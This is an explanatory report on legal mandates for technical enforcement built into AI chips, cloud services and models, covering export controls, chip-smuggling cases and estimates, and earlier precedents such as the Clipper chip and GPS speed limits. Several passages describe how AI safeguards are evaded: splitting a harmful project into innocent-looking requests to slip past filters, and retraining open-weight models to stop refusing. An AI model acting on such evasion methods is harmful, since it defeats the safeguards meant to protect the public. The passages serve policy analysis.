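# Government mandates for enforcement mechanisms built into AI models

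## What does it mean to build enforcement into an AI system?

A government that wants to stop a particular use of artificial intelligence can forbid the use and punish offenders, or it can require the product itself to detect or block the use. The difference is like that between a speed limit and a car that cannot exceed it. The first approach is the usual one, and it relies on legal terms alone. A statute, export licence or contract sets out what people may not do, and enforcement begins when somebody discovers a breach. Under the second approach, a company must equip its chip, cloud service or model with a technical feature, called a built-in control, that carries out part of the enforcement before any investigator is involved.

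A mandate for a built-in control is still a law backed by penalties, but it binds the maker or service provider, while a ban on a use binds the user. Users may be anonymous, abroad or out of reach of any court. The maker or provider can be located and has something to lose, but it may know very little about what its customers are doing.

### Where a control can sit

An enforcement control can be built into any part of the system that handles a chatbot request, and several companies may own those parts. Specialised chips in a data centre do the computation. The data centre's operator is often a cloud company that rents out computing power. The model's developer runs its software on those chips and gives users access through accounts. One filter may check each request before it reaches the model, and another may check the response before it reaches the user.

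The chip is the lowest of them. Computing power attracts regulators because, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), large training runs are physically detectable, governments can restrict access to the chips, and engineers can count the operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains counters for its operations, memory accesses, traffic with other chips and power draw. A chip can also answer timed challenges from landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a prompt reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. None of these measurements reveals who ordered the work, what it is for or who owns the chip. Ownership matters because US licence rules for advanced chips depend partly on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, as the law firm Holland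 & Knight (2026) notes. A chip in Singapore returns the same timings whether it belongs to a local bank or a Chinese company's subsidiary.

The operator of a data centre has more information. Its billing records show which chips a customer rented, for how long, and how they were connected. Ansari describes classifiers, trained on signals such as power and network use, that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work. The operator also cannot fully track a customer who spreads a job over several providers or buys its own hardware. Unless the operator reads the customer's code or data, it can tell that a model is being trained but not what the model is for.

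Providers can link accounts to identities through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, an idea from banking. These checks establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Cloud operators can run them on companies that rent chips, and model developers can run them on people who use a model. The checks are only as reliable as the documents they are based on. After log-in, the provider does not see who is using the account or whether the customer resells access.

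Above the hardware, controls act on the content of requests, which chip counters do not measure. Developers train models to decline certain tasks, such as helping to make a nerve agent. But the user chooses what to tell the model, which cannot independently confirm that the person asking is a doctor or a police officer. It also usually has no record of what the same person asked yesterday from another account. Developers can add filters, which are separate software around the model. Most are classifiers, here meaning second models that read requests or answers and flag or block the prohibited ones. A developer can revise a filter without retraining the main model, and can link its alarms to an account's history. Both the model and its filters have difficulty detecting a harmful project that a user has split into innocent-looking questions.

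How many of these layers remain depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and every request is subject to the account check, the filters and the model's own training. The developer can still close an account or tighten a filter months after release. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, use the model without an account or filters, and train it to stop refusing requests. Enforcement is then possible only through the data centre and the chip, or only through the chip if the user owns the hardware.

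### Export control in plain words

Much of the law in this area is export control, which requires government permission to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on items with both civilian and military uses, and grants permission in the form of licences. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers everything in the United States and every item of US origin wherever it is, so an American chip remains under the regulations even after repeated resale abroad. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

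If a company in California releases controlled technology to an engineer who is a foreign national, the law treats the release as an export to the engineer's country of nationality, even if the technology never leaves the United States. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* defines deemed exports this way and lists universities and high-technology research institutions among the usual applicants for licences. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

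Diversion is the movement of a product to a place or user that its authorization does not cover. For AI, it matters a great deal what is being moved. The simplest case is a chip, which is shipped as a physical object.

Copying a model's weights abroad can also be an export. In January 2025 BIS created a control specifically for weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but not open-weight models. The regulations exclude published software and information anyway, so export law is hard to apply to public downloads. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed the classification for weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*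 (2026).

Remote access fits the scheme worst because the foreign customer receives only the results of a computation, not the chip or the weights. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. It took a similar view of software on a US server, as long as foreign users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully import an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

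The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that opening. An exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing capacity, or about 760 high-end chips by the conversion Perkins Coie used for the 2025 rule. Data centres that work as one networked system count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit just by dividing the chips among buildings. The rule still applies to hardware and does not treat renting out computing power as an export, but it holds the chip's exporter responsible for what it knows about the eventual tenants.

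### The legal routes to a control

Congress could go further by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and it was still moving through Congress on July 30 (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would prescribe a technical feature directly by requiring location verification for exported chips.

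An agency with existing powers can move faster by attaching conditions to a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shows how much technical supervision such conditions can impose. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China with case-by-case review, for applicants that could certify that a list of conditions was met. The receiving facility had to screen its own remote users and limit the cloud services it offered. The applicant had to name remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent laboratory had to test samples from every shipment before it left the United States. BIS issued the policy as a final rule without advance notice or public comment, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows.

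An order to one company is narrower still. BIS can send an exporter an "is informed" letter, which requires that firm to get a licence for particular products. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia has received such letters about sales to China, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for eighteen days.

With technical standards, a standards body writes a detailed specification, and a law or regulator then makes compliance a condition of doing business. China regulates model outputs partly through standards. Governments can also write requirements into procurement contracts. These requirements apply only to their suppliers, and they can weaken built-in controls as well as support them. HSF Kramer reports that by the summer of 2026 the US government had proposed contract terms that would let it freely use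 the AI tools it buys, after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's attempt to impose guardrails on that use.

Whichever route they take, drafters must decide whether to require a specific technique or a result. The January licence rule does both. It sets exact requirements for testing. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there, hold no financial interest in any party and verify listed figures such as memory bandwidth. For remote use, the rule requires a result, that unauthorized access be prevented, and leaves the applicant to describe the customer's checks.

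A mandate that names a specific technique is easy to inspect for compliance, but the technique may become outdated. One proposal, which Ansari traces to a BIS request for comment, would have kept chips from communicating at one gigabyte per second or more outside an approved group, so that nobody could assemble them into a large training cluster. Start-ups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with the leading ones, so the technique has not failed yet, but a limit fixed in statute would be hard to amend in time. A mandate that requires a result leaves room for better methods, but somebody has to define and measure success, and a company that doubts it can comply may cut off lawful users to be safe. When the June order arrived, Anthropic could not separate citizens from foreigners, so it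 switched the models off for everyone.

### One rule at every layer

Suppose the rule is "no use by a sanctioned foreign military". US law already has something close to it. *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (Morrison Foerster) describes "catch-all" controls, under which an exporter needs a licence for any item if it has "knowledge" that the item may serve military intelligence. BIS (2025) warned in a policy statement that access to advanced chips for training AI models could serve military intelligence. Now suppose a sanctioned army wants a model to sort intercepted messages and works through a front company in Malaysia.

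If the rule is a contract clause, it appears in both the chip seller's terms and the model developer's, and the front company signs both. The clause gives the seller grounds to cancel and perhaps to sue, and it will deter an honest reseller who might otherwise not ask questions. But nobody acts against the front company until a bank, a journalist or an intelligence service notices the connection.

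A location check on the chips works better against smuggling. If the front company ships the chips to the army's capital, their replies to the landmark servers arrive too late to be consistent with a location in Malaysia, and they fail the check. But if the chips stay in Malaysia and the army logs in from home, they pass. The check is also too broad, since it would flag a chip in a children's hospital in the sanctioned country as readily as one in a barracks. The data-centre operator might notice a tenant with a large and steady workload, but any successful start-up would have one too.

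An identity check most closely matches the wording of the rule, which is about who the user is. It stops an army that applies in its own name or through a front company whose ownership records lead back to it. It does not stop an army that uses a nominee with no apparent ties to it, a stolen account, or access resold by another customer.

The model itself might refuse a request to sort intercepted military signals by unit and position. But a request to summarise the same messages and list the place names looks like ordinary office work. Training the model to refuse anything military would shut out historians, reporters and the armed forces that the law permits to use it, and the sanctioned army could still claim to be one of them. A filter that examines an account's requests together might detect a pattern that no single request shows. If the army downloads an open-weight model instead, the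 identity check and the filter no longer apply, and the refusal lasts only until somebody removes it.

The wording of a prohibition largely determines which layer can enforce it. Chips are suited to enforcing bans based on location, while bans on a class of people require an identity check. The model and its filters are suited to enforcing bans on a kind of content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, because that content is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Many real prohibitions concern purpose, which no layer measures directly.

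### Feasibility, circumvention and accountability

One of three tests for any of these controls is feasibility, meaning whether engineers can build it, at what cost and how soon. Ansari grades twenty hardware and cloud mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A cloud company's power to suspend a customer is graded as currently deployable, and software that locates a chip by timing its replies as near-term. An off-switch inside the chip that requires fresh permits still needs research and development. Ansari based the grades on published literature and chose the more cautious grade where sources disagreed.

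A control that is easy to build may be just as easy to evade. How well it holds up depends on who is trying to evade it. A company protecting its profits will give up sooner than a state with its own chip laboratories, so Ansari distinguishes between commercial firms, non-state groups and governments. Against governments, Ansari recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering, as in nuclear inspection, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. This standard is easier to meet, but it works only if someone eventually inspects the hardware.

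Accountability concerns who decides what the mechanism blocks, who can change that decision, and who is responsible when it stops a lawful user or lets an unlawful one through. A court can hear both sides of a contract dispute before it orders anything, but a chip that stops working when its permit lapses does so before any hearing. Its owner must then find out whether the manufacturer, the data-centre operator or a government has the authority to turn it back on.

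## How well do legal terms work on their own?

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and developers have banned certain uses in their model licences and terms of service for about as long. For most of that time, no technical feature enforced either kind of rule, so both provide evidence of what a ban achieves by itself. There is much more evidence on chips, because smugglers have to move physical goods past customs officers and find buyers for them.

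### How chips reach China

Chip diversion usually starts with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips lawfully, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

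The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company in a third country, with a real data centre to show visitors. They order large volumes directly from server makers or chip designers and send part of each order to China. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they label shipments as tea or toys.

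Once the chips are in China, dealers can sell them openly, because Chinese law does not forbid the trade. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese public records that universities and research institutions there bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as one item in a much larger contract. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These numbers are small, but C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes three men who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian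 company and send them to China through Thailand.

### How many chips get through

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He gave no figure in that answer, and nobody has a direct count. The available figures are estimates that researchers made from the cases that became public.

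CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with results ranging from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers assigned a range of plausible values to each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and ran a simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges. In the median estimate, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the AI training computing power that China acquired that year.

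Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates the computing power diverted to China in two ways in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. It reduced that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that about 25% of diversion comes to light, which gave 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells in a year, added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, and reached 700,000. Its blended estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

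| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.09 million |
| Epoch AI, as computing power | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two groups' agreement for 2024 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because Epoch took much of its demand-side model from CNAS. Epoch based its 25% detection rate on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Customs statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two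 countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, but large-scale smuggling through Malaysia would produce a gap of this size.

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which until November 2026 the export rules largely left alone.

### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers in its own name, with false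 documents that showed it as the final user. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan and on to the buyer, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The department says the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

Super Micro's own compliance staff were supposed to catch this. For their audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already left for China. They reused some of the replicas when the Commerce Department arranged an inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for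 AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. It recommends that inspectors check visitors' and staff members' credentials in advance and test whether the equipment works.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw is awaiting trial and denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. They have not charged Super Micro itself.

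On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who placed the orders, and that one of those companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar.

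The new charges also matter for the smuggling estimates. Super Micro and Megaspeed together account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of known cases, and Epoch treated them as separate schemes with different suppliers. If both schemes involved some of the same servers, the list counts those servers twice.

### What a seller has to know

A chip may change hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia sells some chips directly to large customers and others to server makers such as Super Micro and Dell. Many chips then pass through one of a few big distributors to a much larger number of small resellers worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the chips.

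Under the export regulations, a seller has "knowledge" of something if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. A court or agency can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoided the facts. BIS's guidance adds a duty to ask questions when a transaction raises a "red flag", such as an order far larger than the buyer's business could use. A seller also may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from explaining what they want the chips for. But a seller that asks reasonable questions and receives convincing lies has met the standard, and the Super Micro indictment largely describes deception of this kind.

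Huang's testimony stayed close to this test. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed" was diverting them or would do so. He told the senators that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres, where staff apparently "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch, and Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found about 86,000. Huang still said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted any. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors, in an opening statement included in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The dispute shows how hard a knowledge standard is to apply. The roughly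 50,000 missing chips are evidence about Megaspeed, but Nvidia's liability depends on what it knew at the time of the sale.

Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export rules still apply to goods after they leave the country. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but it may struggle to collect if the company has no assets within its reach. A criminal case requires an arrest, which often means extradition. Investigators also need company records from the country where the chips disappeared, and they may not get them without that government's help.

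BIS has little money for this work. CNAS put the bureau's total 2025 budget at $191 million, with about $55 million for export enforcement, and found that enforcement funding had fallen in real terms even after BIS took on new duties against Russia and China in 2022. Smugglers in just three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit. The White House requested $313 million for BIS in fiscal year 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the larger sum would close the gap, and they also blame outdated technology. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, identifies staffing abroad as a particular weakness and recommends more investigators, as well as officers posted to transit hubs such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates.

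### Bans in model licences and terms of service

A developer that publishes a model's weights will find violations even harder to detect than a chip seller does, since a download involves no shipment to inspect. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence whose acceptable-use policy prohibits military and espionage uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool, ChatBIT, by training a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further on military material. They intended it to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. The six researchers came from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. Reuters learned of the tool from a paper that the researchers themselves had published that June, which described a research project rather than a system in service.

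Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. Under the licence, it could either terminate the researchers' right to use Llama, which would require them to delete their copies, or sue them in a Californian court. Meta had no way to check whether they had deleted the copies. If it sued, it would have had to show what it had lost through the misuse of a free product, and then persuade a Chinese court to enforce an American judgment against a military institute. Meta announced no lawsuit at the time. Export law did not help either, because US regulations exclude published software.

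Other developers have tried to extend such restrictions to later users. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its BLOOM model in 2022 under a "responsible AI licence", which lists forbidden uses and obliges anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to impose the same list. A later user therefore cannot claim that the restrictions applied only to the first one, but the licence does nothing to reveal a breach. The clauses are also largely untested, as licensors have seldom taken a user to court over a forbidden use. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, a developer would have to rely on contract law, which is weaker against someone who never accepted the contract.

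Terms of service for a hosted model are easier to enforce because the developer can read requests and close accounts, but enforcement then depends on the developer's control over access as well as on the contract. A user who expects to lose an account can still open others under false names, as some companies have done for distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

### When a penalty deters

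Economists have a simple way to describe why some bans fail, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. Suppose a smuggler gains G if nobody detects a shipment and loses F if somebody does, where F includes fines, lost goods and any other cost of being caught. If the chance of getting caught is p, the smuggler's average result is (1 − p) × G − p × F. The shipment stops being worthwhile when that sum falls below zero, which happens when

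p > G / (G + F).

If a smuggler gains $5 million from a successful shipment and loses $20 million when caught, smuggling breaks even when the chance of getting caught is 5/25, or 20%. At 10%, the smuggler makes an average of $2.5 million per shipment. At 30%, the smuggler loses an average of $2.5 million. Real cases may have similar proportions. CNAS's three cases brought in an average of about $47 million in profit, and it estimated that documented smuggling cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. Those figures put the break-even chance at about 19%.

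Epoch assumes that 25% of diversion is detected, which is above both thresholds, yet it estimates that smuggling grew from 2024 to 2025. Part of the explanation is that Epoch counts a case as detected when it appears in an indictment or a newspaper, and many people in such cases never pay anything. If one in three paid, the chance of punishment would be about 8%, and the smuggler in the example would still make an average of $3 million per shipment.

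A government can try to compensate for a low chance of getting caught with heavier penalties, but the sums quickly become unrealistic. If the chance is 5%, deterring a $5 million gain takes a loss of more than $95 million, which a shell company with $1 million in the bank cannot pay. If its owners stand to lose only that $1 million, the chance of getting caught must exceed 83% to deter them.

This is why built-in controls attract interest. A location check does not change the fine or the smuggler's profit margin, but it can raise the chance of detection for every chip, whereas an inspector has time to visit only a few warehouses. In the Super Micro case, stickers and empty casings allegedly stood in for working servers. A replica has no working chip to answer a timed challenge. Nvidia has already developed software to locate its chips, as Huang told the senators. Such a check has a limit,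 however, because p in the formula is the chance of a penalty, not just of an alarm. Avellar and Grunewald stress that verification only detects violations and that investigators must follow up. If BIS has no one to send when a chip fails to reply, the check will hardly deter smugglers.

Law can also raise the chance of detection. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers, following the model of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The commission's programme has helped to collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. A scheme involving false invoices, a logistics firm and thousands of fake servers has many potential informants.

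### Where legal terms work well

The smuggling estimates count only violations, so they leave out sales that companies declined to make because of the law. A listed company can lose market value and access to credit, and its executives can go to prison, so its F is very large and even a small chance of detection may be enough to deter it. When prosecutors announced the charges in March, Super Micro's shares fell by about 12% in after-hours trading, although the company was not a defendant, Fortune (2026) reported. Super Micro dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two. Such risks do not guarantee compliance, however, and Super Micro had run into trouble over export controls before, according to Fortune (2026).

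The ban puts buyers at a disadvantage even when smuggling succeeds. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese laboratory with a fixed budget gets fewer of them. The laboratory also has no ordinary claim on Nvidia for repairs or support.

Legal terms are also easy to write and quick to change. The US government extended its chip rules to more products in October 2023 and added a licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then lifted the restriction that July. None of these changes required a new chip design. Private licences can change even faster. Within days of the Reuters report about ChatBIT, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, despite the general ban on military use. If Meta had somehow built that ban into the weights, it would have had to produce and distribute a different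 model.

A person accused of breaking a rule can also answer the accusation. Liaw is entitled to a trial, where prosecutors must prove what he knew and intended, and can use messages, invoices and witnesses as evidence. CSIS argues for funding this kind of investigation before mandating new hardware, since a location check cannot show what a chip is used for. An investigator with access to the company's records may be able to find out.

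## What happened when earlier technologies were required to enforce rules?

Starting in the early 1990s, long before AI chips existed, the United States required or pressed companies to build rule-enforcing controls into telephones, web software, satellite-navigation receivers and digital recorders. Only the limit on navigation receivers still works roughly as its designers intended. Two companies also restricted their own products without being legally required to, and their experience helps show how much difference the law itself makes.

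### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls, scrambling them with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key could understand them. Officials feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and the National Security Agency hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts how the government persuaded AT&T to recall the first model and sell one built around the new chip.

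The government encouraged companies to adopt the Clipper chip but did not require it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced "a voluntary program" and promised that the Attorney General would buy several thousand devices. A planning document published by the privacy group EPIC (1993) put the order at 9,000 devices, for about $9 million. Export law gave companies another incentive, because they needed a licence to sell encryption equipment abroad and could expect easier treatment if they used Clipper.

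The chip gave investigators access through key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a key. Each chip had a permanent "unit key", split into two halves that two government agencies would store separately. For every call, the two telephones set up a temporary key to encrypt the conversation. The sending chip transmitted a "law enforcement access field", which contained the chip's serial number, a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the unit key, and a checksum (a short number calculated from the call's keys and settings). The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key". An investigator with a court order could open the field, read the serial number, collect the two halves of the unit key and decrypt the call.

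All this depended on the field being genuine. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid field, but it did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not check whether the locked copy inside was real. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could try made-up fields until one passed. The call would then have the full protection of the government's cipher, but the field would be useless to an investigator. In his draft paper, he put the search at 28 minutes. Each extra bit in the checksum would have doubled that time, so a 64-bit checksum would have raised it to about 15 billion years.

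The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, replied in June 1994. Its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that 28 minutes was too long to set up a telephone call. It added that anyone determined to avoid a wiretap would do something simpler, such as buy a device without escrow or encrypt the call a second time. This was a fair defence of the checksum, but it conceded the larger weakness that a criminal could avoid the control by not buying the product.

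Few people bought AT&T's Clipper device. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone security devices by early 1996, including models without a Clipper chip. If the government bought all 9,000 it had planned to, it accounted for at least 60% of sales. A former AT&T employee wrote in a caption on Flickr's *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

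Blaze doubts that a sounder chip would have saved the scheme. Clipper required special hardware when software could encrypt messages for almost nothing, and its store of unit keys would have been an attractive target for spies and thieves. Opponents of "backdoors" in AI chips now raise a similar worry. The government abandoned key escrow by the end of the decade. Blaze notes that in 2010 investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence, because they could usually find an unencrypted copy on a computer. That figure predates the spread of encrypted messaging apps, so it is weak evidence about wiretaps today.

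### Export-grade encryption

While it promoted Clipper, the government also limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could sell abroad. US law classed encryption as a munition. Anyone could make and use it in the United States, but exporting it required a State Department licence, and so did offering free encryption software for download. Many companies therefore produced a weaker version for foreign customers, with keys short enough for a well-equipped government to break.

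Longer keys take longer to guess. A 40-bit key, a common length for export products, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. AT&T's telephone devices included an exportable model with a 40-bit cipher.

Web software contained the same compromise. When a browser connects to a secure site, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. The standard for these connections included weak "export" methods alongside strong ones. Around 2000, the government relaxed the rules to let companies export mass-market products with strong encryption. Many servers still accepted the export methods after that, which did no visible harm and kept very old browsers working.

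In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK that exploited these leftovers. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public wireless hotspot, could alter a browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade encryption. A server that still supported the method would answer with a 512-bit key. Several widely used browsers had a bug that made them accept this weak key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic. DigiCert (2015), a company that issues security certificates for websites, reported that on March 6 the flaw affected 9.5% of the million most popular sites and 36.7% of all sites with certificates that browsers trusted.

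Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described a related flaw called Logjam. The flaw was in the design of the connection standard, so even browsers without bugs were exposed. According to Darknet, a security news site, 8.4% of the top million domains were initially vulnerable. The export method relied on a large prime number, and most servers used the same few primes. An attacker could do one long calculation for a given prime and then break each connection that used it almost immediately. The researchers did this calculation for the most common 512-bit prime, which was enough to attack about 80% of the servers that still supported the method.

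The short keys served their purpose for a while. Blaze says the export rules discouraged companies from putting strong encryption into their products even as the need for it became obvious. How much intelligence the government gained from this is not public. But a 1990s restriction aimed at foreigners left Americans' own web traffic open to attack about fifteen years after its repeal, because software still contained the code that companies had written to comply with it.

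### Satellite-navigation receivers

A GPS receiver calculates its position and speed from satellite signals, and the same calculation could be used to steer a missile. Many civilian receivers therefore stop giving results when they move too fast or climb too high, which makes them the closest precedent for an AI chip with export compliance built in.

According to its manual, Trimble's R7 GPS receiver cuts off navigation results when it calculates that its speed is above 1,000 knots (about 514 metres per second) or its altitude is above 18,000 metres, and it keeps resetting until it is back within the limits. Trimble calls these "COCOM limits", after the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War, and attributes them to a US Commerce Department requirement for "all exportable GPS products".

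The current rule is narrower than that. It comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of countries that coordinate their controls on missile technology. Its control list covers receivers designed for aircraft that can provide navigation information above 600 metres per second, and sets no altitude limit for them (MTCR, 2024). Receivers designed for missiles are on the list whatever their speed. In the United States, a civilian receiver that exceeds the limit goes into a controlled category, and the exporter loses access to some of the usual licensing exceptions. Typical commercial receivers fall into a category with much lighter controls (Kim, 2022, *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*).

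The law makes a receiver without a cut-off harder to export, but it does not order anyone to install one. Manufacturers have responded by adding a few lines of software. They could still sell receivers that worked at higher speeds at home. *Export laws don't just affect crypto* (Adams, 1996), a mailing-list post, quotes a specification sheet that offered American buyers versions that worked at up to 25,000 nautical miles per hour.

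Several things help explain why this control has lasted for decades. The receiver already calculates its own speed, so checking the limit takes almost no extra computation. Hardly any customer reaches the limit, since even an airliner cruises at only about 250 metres per second. Makers in other member countries must follow the same control list, so American companies lose few sales to rivals with looser rules. Customers who need faster receivers, such as satellite builders, can apply for a licence instead of tampering with the product.

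The altitude cut-off is cruder, because a research balloon drifting slowly at 30 kilometres would trigger it on a receiver like Trimble's. The rule has lasted a long time, but that is weak evidence that it has stopped many missiles. Civilian GPS signals are public, and a state with competent engineers can build a receiver without a cut-off. The limit mainly keeps ready-made receivers away from people who could not build their own.

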